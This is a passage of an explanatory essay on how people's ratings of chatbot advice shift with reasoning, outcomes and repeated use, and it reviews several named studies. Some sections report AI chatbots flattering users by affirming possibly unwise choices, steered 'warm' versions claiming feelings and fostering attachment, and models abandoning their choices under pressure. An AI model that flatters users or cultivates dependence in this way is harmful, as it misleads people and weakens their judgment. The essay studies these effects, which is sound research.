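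Even if the effect is real, a more moderate score isn't necessarily a better one. Someone who was served raw chicken should probably give the meal a 1, and if writing a careful paragraph raises her score to 2, the restaurant's rating becomes less informative. The instructions asked for an "objective" review, which may itself have encouraged people who read them before scoring to score more moderately. Nobody measured the quality of the meals independently, so we can't tell from the experiments which order produced more accurate scores.

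In the second experiment, the gap in scores between satisfying and dissatisfying meals was 3.07 points for people who scored first and 2.30 for those who wrote first. This is a reason to keep the order fixed, because a team that changed it between two tests of a chatbot could mistake a similar shift for a change in the chatbot.

### When reasons lead people astray

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that analysing reasons can make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), they had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings correlated with the experts' rankings at about 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.55 for students who gave no reasons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.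 A second experiment, on choosing university courses, had a similar result.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that come easily to mind and sound plausible, then adjust their opinion to match. A student might mention a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe, even though it had little to do with her enjoyment.

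Students who simply tasted the jam agreed with the experts fairly well, so the drop in agreement needs explaining even if students are entitled to their own tastes. The experiment involved no advice, so applying it to chatbots is a guess, though a plausible one. A rater who senses that a reply is evasive may struggle to say why. If she has to write something, she may mention its clear headings and talk herself into a higher score.

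Fermi questions are different because people reach the answer by reasoning through steps. Someone who multiplies the wrong numbers can find the mistake by writing out those steps. So explaining first is more likely to help with a calculation or a plan than with a judgment of tone or overall appeal.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, and a specific explanation makes a choice look considered. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by secretly switching some of the choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the response the person had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to justify the selection. Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness. In the original experiments,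 people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time.

Wu's participants objected to 9 per cent. Language models sorted the 200 written justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports checking all the classifications by hand.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
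| Details from the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the response switched in | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and she praised it as "specific and accurate".

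The 91 per cent of switches that went unchallenged is not an error rate for ordinary annotation, where nobody switches the answers and both responses often stay on the screen. Wu's page showed only one response, so people had to notice the switch from memory, and they had little reason to distrust the page. Some probably noticed and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected during the task described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment cannot show how many preferences had changed.

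The justifications undermine the idea that a stated reason reveals a settled preference. In 113 of the 200 cases, the justification either fitted both responses or described the one that the person had turned down moments earlier. A developer who read only these justifications could not have told which response the person had chosen, or would have guessed wrong. However, 69 justifications still described the original choice, so something of the first judgment had survived even though the person raised no objection. Many of the preferences may also have been weak to begin with, as participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time.

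So a developer shouldn't decide which ratings to keep by how fluently people explain them. To find out whether a preference is stable, it is better to show the person the same pair later, without revealing their first choice, and ask them to choose again.

### A pause, reasons first, or a second look

A forced pause is the simplest of the three options to build. It suits advice whose faults are visible on the page, such as a budget that doesn't add up, but it helps little when the advice depends on a missing fact. It works better when raters have a specific task, such as checking whether the reply covers both job offers, because otherwise they may just wait for the timer to run out. Pausing everyone takes a lot of time. The full time allowed for a Fermi question was 17 times the first 15 seconds. Since confident answers changed less often, a form could ask how sure raters are and give extra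 time mainly to those who are unsure. This would miss some confident raters who are wrong, but many of them will need a missing fact more than another four minutes.

Asking for reasons before the score makes sense when someone can check the reasons, as with a calculation or a comparison against agreed criteria. For tone, style or general satisfaction, asking for the score first is safer, because the explanation may replace the impression the form was meant to record. A form can also ask for a score, then reasons, then a revised score, and keep both scores. Some people will defend their first score, so the second is not independent. A team that is unsure can randomly assign raters to give reasons first or the score first for a few hundred ratings, and see which scores agree better with an expert's assessment of the same advice.

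Asking raters to look again the next day is the most intuitively appealing option, but it has the least evidence behind it. Evans, Wang and Wu all took their measurements within minutes. A second look may help someone who first read the advice in a hurry or while upset about a quarrel, but that is conjecture. The form should show the rater the original advice, so that she isn't rating her memory of it, and should hide her first score.

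A day also gives her time to learn things, and like the man in the browser study, she may attribute the change in her score to thought alone. The form should ask whether she has looked anything up, discussed the advice or acted on it. If she has, her new score doesn't show the effect of reflection alone.

The request for a second look should be neutral as well. When Wu told language models that the response they had rejected was much better and suggested they reconsider, the typical model changed its choice in about 91 per cent of trials. People may be less easily swayed, but a rater who is asked "are you sure?" can reasonably infer that somebody disliked her first answer. Telling all raters at the start that they will rate some of the advice twice weakens that hint.

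## Asking again after the advice has been used

Suppose the woman with two job options took the one at the new company, as the chatbot suggested. Three months later she knows things she could not have learned by rereading the advice, such as the tax on her signing bonus and whether she gets on with her manager. If she rates the advice now, her rating will be outcome-informed. She has much better evidence than on the first day, but her rating will also reflect luck and a guess about how the promotion would have gone.

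A developer who wants people to rate advice after using it must first work out when to ask. Some people act on advice within an hour and others after a month, and the chatbot usually has no record that they did.

### Asking when a related email arrives

BITE, the browser extension in the two-week study, is meant to solve this problem by monitoring the user's email. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built it for Chrome, and it works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It goes through five steps.

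1. *Detect the topic.* A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics on which people often act, such as shopping, travel, homework and job applications, or into "other". In a test on 200 everyday conversations, the model chose the right category 77 per cent of the time.
2. *Ask for a first rating.* If the topic is on the list, a pop-up asks the user to rate the response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm. She can ignore it.
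3. *Look for a related email.* When she opens a message in Gmail, the extension sorts it into a topic too, and compares its words with those of her earlier conversations on that topic. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.
4. *Ask again.* A second screen shows her the original conversation. It asks whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently.
5. *Ask for the browsing record.* The extension stores the sites she visits, the page titles and the times on her own computer. It asks whether she will share the relevant part of this record, and only for the interval between the conversation and the email.

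Asking for consent at the last step lets people see what they would be sharing and why. Most participants were comfortable with it, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

The matching rule is weaker. The score is a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. If a conversation contains 200 distinct words and an email contains 100, the score can't be higher than 100/200 = 0.5, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. A short booking confirmation therefore can't match a long discussion of where to stay. Dividing by the number of distinct words in the shorter text would remove this obstacle but would also produce more false matches.

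Homework made up 69 per cent of the 182 conversations that the extension captured from its eight users, followed by shopping (9.6 per cent), productivity (7 per cent) and travel (5.8 per cent). People rated 71 conversations twice, with a median gap of 47.9 hours between the ratings. A median so close to two days is surprising if the arrival of emails set the timing, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't explain it.

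The table shows how people revised their ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if people had no tendency to revise their ratings in one direction more than the other.

| Quality rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
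| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harm | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Most of the revisions were unfavourable to the chatbot. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used interviews to identify three reasons for them. The first was what happened when people used the advice, for example by running code the chatbot had written or cooking from its recipe. A poor result didn't always discredit the whole answer. One man used a travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels, but rearranged the schedule and looked up the prices elsewhere.

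The second reason was verification, which lowered the rating given by the woman who had passed on a repealed workplace policy. Checking can also confirm an answer. Another participant routinely checked a chatbot's hotel suggestions against Google Maps and a hotel-points app to decide which were practical.

The third reason, which the researchers call context reconstruction, was that people had something to help them recall what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what happened next. A stored conversation or a list of the pages they visited helps with this. People found it harder to recall these details after a long exchange in which they had revised the same work many times.

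### Twenty-nine lowered ratings, perhaps from four people

The reported p-value for clarity, .068, looks too high at first. People changed 29 clarity ratings and lowered every one. If these were independent judgments, each as likely to go up as down, the chance of all 29 moving the same way would be about 1 in 270 million. The p-value for accuracy also looks too high. It is above .1, yet under the same assumptions 20 decreases out of 23 changes would happen about once in 2,000 tries.

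The most likely explanation is that the researchers tested one value per person. They used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises and falls balance. In its usual approximate form, the test gives p = .068 when exactly four people's values change, all downwards and by different amounts. It gives p = .083, the result for harm, when three people's values rise by the same amount. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't say what unit they tested, so this is inferred from their figures. If the inference is right and each value was a person's average change, all 29 lowered clarity ratings came from four people.

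Testing one value per person would be better, because someone who discusses homework with a chatbot every evening might lower a dozen ratings for the same reason, and counting those as independent evidence would overstate the findings. But with one value per person, each row of the table is based on at most eight values. The study can show that people revise their ratings after two days, and it gives good examples of why, but it can't show how common such revisions are among other users.

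The trust result is also fragile because the researchers tested five qualities and mention no correction for multiple tests. With five independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is about 23 per cent. A simple correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives .01, and the trust result's p-value of .045 is well above that. The pop-up also asked about a sixth quality, helpfulness, but the published comparison leaves it out even though it is the question most developers ask.

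Not all of the second ratings should be called outcome-informed, either. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the email only as a sign that something related may have happened. It doesn't show that the person followed the advice, and a student who opens a message about an assignment may learn nothing about whether the chatbot explained it correctly. The extension also misses anything people do in person or on a phone. The questions themselves may also have caused some of the revisions, as they did for the participant who grew warier of praise after repeated surveys. Researchers would need a control group to separate that effect from the effect of events.

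### Two to three weeks after personal advice

A much larger trial had such a group. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants chose to talk about health, careers or relationships, and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, and each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

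In eight of the nine conditions, the chatbot discussed the person's problem. These eight combined three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the chatbot had access to the person's details and earlier answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were feeling.

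About 95 per cent of participants answered the second survey, which paid £18 an hour, up from £12 for the first. In the browser study, only 39 per cent of conversations received both ratings. A scheduled survey with decent pay seems to be a more dependable way to reach people again than waiting for an email, although it will reach some of them before they have acted on the advice.

Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies. Access to personal details raised the first group's figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Over 60 per cent followed even advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes, so people didn't seem to be more careful when more was at stake.

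The best predictor of whether people followed the advice was whether they had said, straight after the conversation, that they intended to. Once the analysis included that intention, their first ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not clearly improve the prediction. This supports asking about intentions on a first-rating form, at least if the aim is to predict who will act on the advice.

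The researchers detected no lasting effect of the advice on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. The hobby group also had a pleasant conversation in which the chatbot made suggestions, so the trial doesn't show whether personal advice is better than no conversation at all. A general measure of well-being may also miss a real benefit, since someone could get good advice about a pension and feel no happier three weeks later.

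When asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it doesn't by itself show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some people reported what they thought the study expected. The wording may also have contributed, because someone who followed no advice would find it hard to say that "the advice you followed" helped.

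The control group also puts the bad outcomes in perspective. In every condition, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people crossed the threshold on a short screening questionnaire for depression or anxiety. Someone who got worse after discussing her marriage with a chatbot could easily blame the conversation, yet people who had talked about gardening or football got worse at much the same rate. (The researchers screened out replies that an automated grader flagged as potentially harmful, so the trial can't show what an unfiltered chatbot would do.)

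### Sound advice and bad luck

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that chance determined the outcome. This is called outcome bias. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. One case described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. His physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation, which would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it.

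The students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The physician had the same information in both versions, and the researchers told the students to evaluate the thinking behind the decision. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings had shown the bias.

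Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people who each read only one version, which is closer to real life. The difference in ratings between the success and failure versions was 0.77 standard deviations in one pair of cases and 1.1 in the other, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who said outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

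Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments measured something similar to trust in an adviser. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between decks of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. Of the 56 who read that they had won, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that they had lost, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. When trust falls after advice turns out badly, the fall may therefore be partly a reaction to bad luck.

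Hindsight bias makes this worse. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how an episode had ended and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. The people who had been told the ending gave higher probabilities than people who hadn't. If the woman's new employer lays her off, she may feel that the chatbot should have predicted the layoff, and rate its advice lower for that as well as for the loss of her job.

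People can also misremember their own expectations. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their earlier expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they had been. However, they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew them, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, so hindsight doesn't distort every judgment in the same direction. Studies should record the first rating at the time, because asking someone three months later what she originally thought of the advice will not recover it.

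Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reasonable clue to a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For advice, the strength of this evidence depends largely on what the result reveals. When the television buyer gets home and finds that her set isn't 8K, she has discovered an error that was already in the chatbot's recommendation, and luck played no part. When a patient dies in an operation with a known 8 per cent risk, the death reveals much less about whether the recommendation was sound.

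Luck also matters less in an average over many users than in a single rating. If two chatbots each advise 1,000 people on similar problems, good and bad luck will roughly even out, and the chatbot with better outcome-informed ratings has probably given better advice. Averaging doesn't help when everyone shares the same luck, as when a chatbot tells them all to buy the same stock. It also doesn't help when the danger is rare. If a chatbot advised people to cancel their home insurance, nearly all of them would save money, and a survey of 1,000 of them a year later could easily find everyone satisfied because none of their houses had burned down.

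Often the rater can't see the alternative either. The dishwasher buyer in the shopping study never learned about the cheaper machine, and the woman who changed jobs will never know what the promotion would have been like. Showing people what the other option would have brought works for a fixed fact such as a price, but if the result depends on chance, their ratings will also reflect luck in the option not taken. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a man takes $200 for certain instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision at 15.1 when they read that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when they read that it would have won.

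### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Someone can also use an AI tool for months and misjudge whether it helped, even when luck played no particular part in the results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared how much developers believed AI had sped them up with its actual effect on their speed. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one.

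Before the random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24 per cent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut task time by 20 per cent, but tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long each task had taken when they finished it. The researchers had screen recordings of much of the work. These fairly specific reports contradicted the developers' own overall impression. The developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. The researchers could find the difference only by comparing many randomly assigned tasks.

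The trial had few participants, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. A developer might also reasonably prefer a slower tool that demands less effort. Her favourable rating would then describe her experience accurately, though it would be wrong as a measure of speed.

The slowdown shouldn't be assumed to hold for current tools. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original study now took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took 4 per cent less (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

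METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and lower pay probably discouraged some people. Task times also became harder to measure, because developers who used several AI agents at once worked on something else while they waited.

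People's impressions have since become more favourable. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made them about three times as fast, and reported that it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this was because they had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind. The tools have improved a good deal since early 2025, so the respondents may well be right that they are faster, but the survey can't confirm by how much. Anyone who asks users how much time an AI adviser has saved them will face the same difficulty.

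### Wording the question

"Was the advice good?" is a poor question to ask after someone has used the advice, because a yes can mean several things. A rater who asked a chatbot about a job might mean that she is happy in the job, that the chatbot got its facts right, or that she would have been worse off without the advice. A follow-up form should ask about each of these separately.

| Question | What the answer can show | Where it can go wrong |
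|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the advice did you follow, and what did you change? | Whether there is any result to judge, and which part of the advice it belongs to | People may overstate how closely they followed it |
| Have you learned anything since that was already true when you asked? | False claims and omissions | She can report only what she happened to find out |
| How satisfied are you with how things turned out? | The result, luck included | It isn't a score for the adviser |
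| Going only by what you had told the chatbot and what it could have looked up that day, how good was the advice? | The quality of the advice | Knowing the result still affects the answer |
| What would you have done without it? | Whether the advice changed anything | It is a guess about something that never happened |

The first question should come before all the others, and the form should skip the third for anyone who followed nothing. Otherwise it will repeat the problem with "the advice you followed". An answer of "not yet" is useful too, because the developer then knows to ask again later. The second question distinguishes the missing 8K from the death on the operating table, and another person can check the answer. Asking about satisfaction with the result before the quality of the advice lets the rater record her disappointment first, which may keep some of it out of her next answer,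 though none of these experiments tested that order.

The wording of the fourth question can help people set aside what they have learned, but only partly. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew how an event had ended gave that ending an average probability of 58.85 per cent. When asked to judge as if they did not know the ending, the same participants gave an average of 49.22 per cent. But that result concerns probability estimates. Baron and Hershey clearly instructed students to rate the thinking, and the outcome still affected their ratings of its quality.

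A bad outcome can also affect answers to indirect questions about the future, such as whether the rater would trust the adviser with a similar decision or recommend it to a friend. The card players who lost became less willing to let the same classmate choose again. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked students to predict how competent a physician would be in future, and explained that other staff had carried out the operation. The students still predicted less competence after a bad outcome.

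When the quality of the advice matters more than the user's opinion of it, it is safer to give the fourth question to someone who doesn't know the result. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a decision from the viewpoint of the person who made it, and that is easier for a reader who never learned the outcome. This reader would receive the original conversation and the facts available at the time, and rate the advice on the same scale as the user.

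In the case of the woman who lost her new job, such a reader could check whether the company had already announced losses when the chatbot recommended it. If it had, the chatbot left out something important, and the advice deserves its low rating. If there was no sign of trouble, the advice should get a higher score, but her low satisfaction rating should stand.

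## Rating the same adviser over days and weeks

Someone who talks to a chatbot every weekday for a month finds out whether it repeats itself, whether it ever disagrees with her, and whether its friendliness becomes irritating. Developers learn little about this from ratings of single conversations. Since December 2025, researchers have published three randomised trials in which people rated the same adviser repeatedly. In the longest trial, an adviser that people favoured early on later lost most of its lead.

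### Four weeks with a warm or a cool chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from relationship-avoiding ones, which were cold and formal, to relationship-seeking ones, which joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if they wanted to get closer to the user.

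To make the five versions, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply, to calculate a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards the relationship-seeking reply. Adding the vector at half or full strength produced two warm versions, subtracting it produced two cool ones, and the fifth was the unaltered model. Steering is harder for users to override than written instructions, which would have been simpler to use. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model barely shifted.

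The main trial had 2,028 participants, representative of UK adults in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy. After each conversation they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales: dislike to like, boring to engaging, and unhelpful to helpful. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

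In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19. Both groups rated their chatbot equally often, so repeatedly filling in the form can't easily explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions.

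People preferred the version with half-strength warmth to the full-strength one, which seems to have put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unaltered model to that most appealing version.

Ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, showed no clear trend over the month. On average, the warm versions scored 0.22 points higher than the cool ones, with a plausible range from −1.85 to 2.29. A developer who relied on the first session would therefore have overestimated how engaging people would find a warm chatbot after a month, but would have been right that it was no more helpful.

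However, helpfulness ratings of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to those of policy conversations, and averaged 4.3 points lower over the month. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, even a first rating of helpfulness may be too favourable.

### Liking an adviser and wanting it

Kirk and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were becoming attached to a chatbot they enjoyed less. They borrowed the distinction between liking and wanting from research on motivation and addiction. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains liking as the pleasure something gives and wanting as the pull towards getting it. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, reduced people's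 reported desire for more food or more of a drug without reducing how pleasant they found it. In addiction, wanting grows while liking may fall or stay the same. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* stresses that the theory never required liking to fall, only that wanting should grow more than liking does.

In the chatbot trial, the researchers measured liking through ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting through separation distress, asking people each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and more steeply for warmer versions. Over the same period, people's combined score for feeling connected to the chatbot, feeling understood by it and believing it was aware of their thoughts fell by 1.7 points a week,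 again more steeply for warmer versions.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence of attachment than it sounds, because most of it came in the fourth and final week, when "finished this week" meant the end of the conversations rather than a break until Monday. People might agree more strongly then even if their attachment had not grown. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* also notes that wanting, in the technical sense, can be unconscious, so reported sadness measures it only roughly.

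Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. Within the month-long trial, the warm versions together did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cool ones.

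The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of developing dependency in the 23 per cent of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, however slightly, and sadness in the last week will have pushed some people into the group. Comparing the warm and cool versions is more informative because the trial ended for users of both kinds. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more person showed this pattern. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after the month.

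### Five days of personalised advice

Some ratings change within days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or one with a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

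After the first session, both personalised chatbots did worse than the one with no personal information, with agreement 0.39 points lower in the questionnaire group and 0.34 points lower in the memory group. Willingness to act then rose in all three groups. The rise was fastest in the questionnaire group, where the reported trends imply that the gap had shrunk to about 0.2 points by the fifth day. The memory group showed no clear sign of catching up.

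Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them, then get used to it. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory chatbot had no memories in the first session. In that session it differed from the unpersonalised chatbot only in its long instructions on how to personalise replies, which the researchers acknowledge may have caused the difference. The evidence that the questionnaire group caught up is also weak, with a p-value of .046 in an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests.

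In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the days went on, and felt closer to it. This seems to conflict with the flat helpfulness ratings in the four-week trial, but the daily topics may explain some of the rise. They began with describing an ideal relationship and ended with planning a difficult conversation. Advice about what to say to a particular person is easier to act on than advice about ideals, so people might have rated the fifth day higher even if they had never used the chatbot before. Giving people the topics in random order would have separated the effect of topic from the effect of repeated use.

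### Three weeks of agreement

The single-session experiments on personal disputes found that people rate an affirming reply more highly, but could not show whether they tire of constant agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults that helps answer this. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Including a neutral chatbot improves on comparing only approval with disapproval. The researchers produced its replies by having a language model write an answer and then removing any validating language.

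People who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal situations. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement could do some harm.

Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred people, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group. This small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, appeared early and persisted, so a survey after the first week would probably have detected it.

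Ibrahim and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference between the groups might be explained by other things they had measured. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59 per cent, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent, and feeling better afterwards for 34 per cent. These add up to more than 100 because they overlap. Feeling more certain of one's views didn't explain the difference. The percentages are suggestive at best, because the researchers randomised how the chatbot behaved but not whether people felt understood. Someone who has already started to prefer the chatbot may be more willing to say that it understands her.

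People felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot, whereas perceived understanding fell in the four-week trial of the warm one. They also kept rating the affirming chatbot's conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs. The two trials used different models and topics, and Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected, so the conflict may come partly from the questions. Still, a developer who compared the affirming and neutral chatbots by average rating after three weeks would have chosen the affirming one, which suggests that waiting may not correct for flattery.

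### Why ratings change with use

If a rating changes over a month of use, the novelty may have worn off, the user may have learned how good the adviser is, or the adviser may have changed the user. These explanations have different consequences, and a trend in ratings alone rarely shows which is correct.

A fall in ratings over time can be hard to interpret. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an older experiment in which Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people chat with Mitsuku, a social chatbot, seven times over three weeks, and found that people's attraction to it fell. The novelty of talking to a machine may have worn off, or people may have discovered that Mitsuku's conversation was limited, in which case the later ratings were better informed.

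In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a stranger. They then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. At first glance, this difference suggests that the adviser changed its users.

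But the group sizes implied by the reported statistics suggest that about 68 per cent of the chatbot group and about 62 per cent of the stranger group had wanted AI to begin with. If so, talking to the chatbot hardly changed the share who preferred AI, and most of the gap between the groups came from people who warmed to strangers after talking to one. They also rated their partner as less judgmental than they had expected, which suggests that they had learned something about strangers.

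Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted participants' preferences from people towards AI, but only when they became personal. Learning could explain this too, because someone who never tells a chatbot anything personal can't find out how it would respond.

The clearest sign that an adviser changed its users comes from the four-week trial. After a month, the belief that AI systems are actually conscious was about 5 points out of 100 stronger among people who had used a warm version than among those who had used a cool one. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Both groups had talked to the same underlying model, and the warm versions claimed to have feelings because the researchers had added a vector. The two groups can't both have learned the truth about AI, so something other than good evidence must have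 changed the beliefs of at least one.

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to collect more than repeated scores:

| Measurement | Novelty wearing off | Learning about quality | Being changed by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after a break of several weeks | Recover at least partly | Stay roughly the same | May persist or fade slowly |
| Match between ratings and an expert's assessment of the advice | No reason to improve | Improves | Could improve or get worse |
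| What people say they want from any adviser | Stays the same | Mostly stays the same | Moves towards what they have been using |
| Preferences after users of two advisers swap for a few weeks | Both groups favour whichever is new | The groups come to agree | Each group still favours the style it had first |

The swap is the most useful of these tests. Without it, two groups could disagree because each knows only one adviser. If they still disagree after using both, lack of information is a less likely reason. None of the three trials included a swap, so their results can be matched only loosely to the explanations. Novelty could explain why ratings of the warm versions fell, but not why ratings of the cool ones rose. The rise suggests that people were getting used to a manner they had disliked or had begun to see its merits. The stable ratings of helpfulness are some evidence against the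 idea that people were learning how useful the chatbots were.

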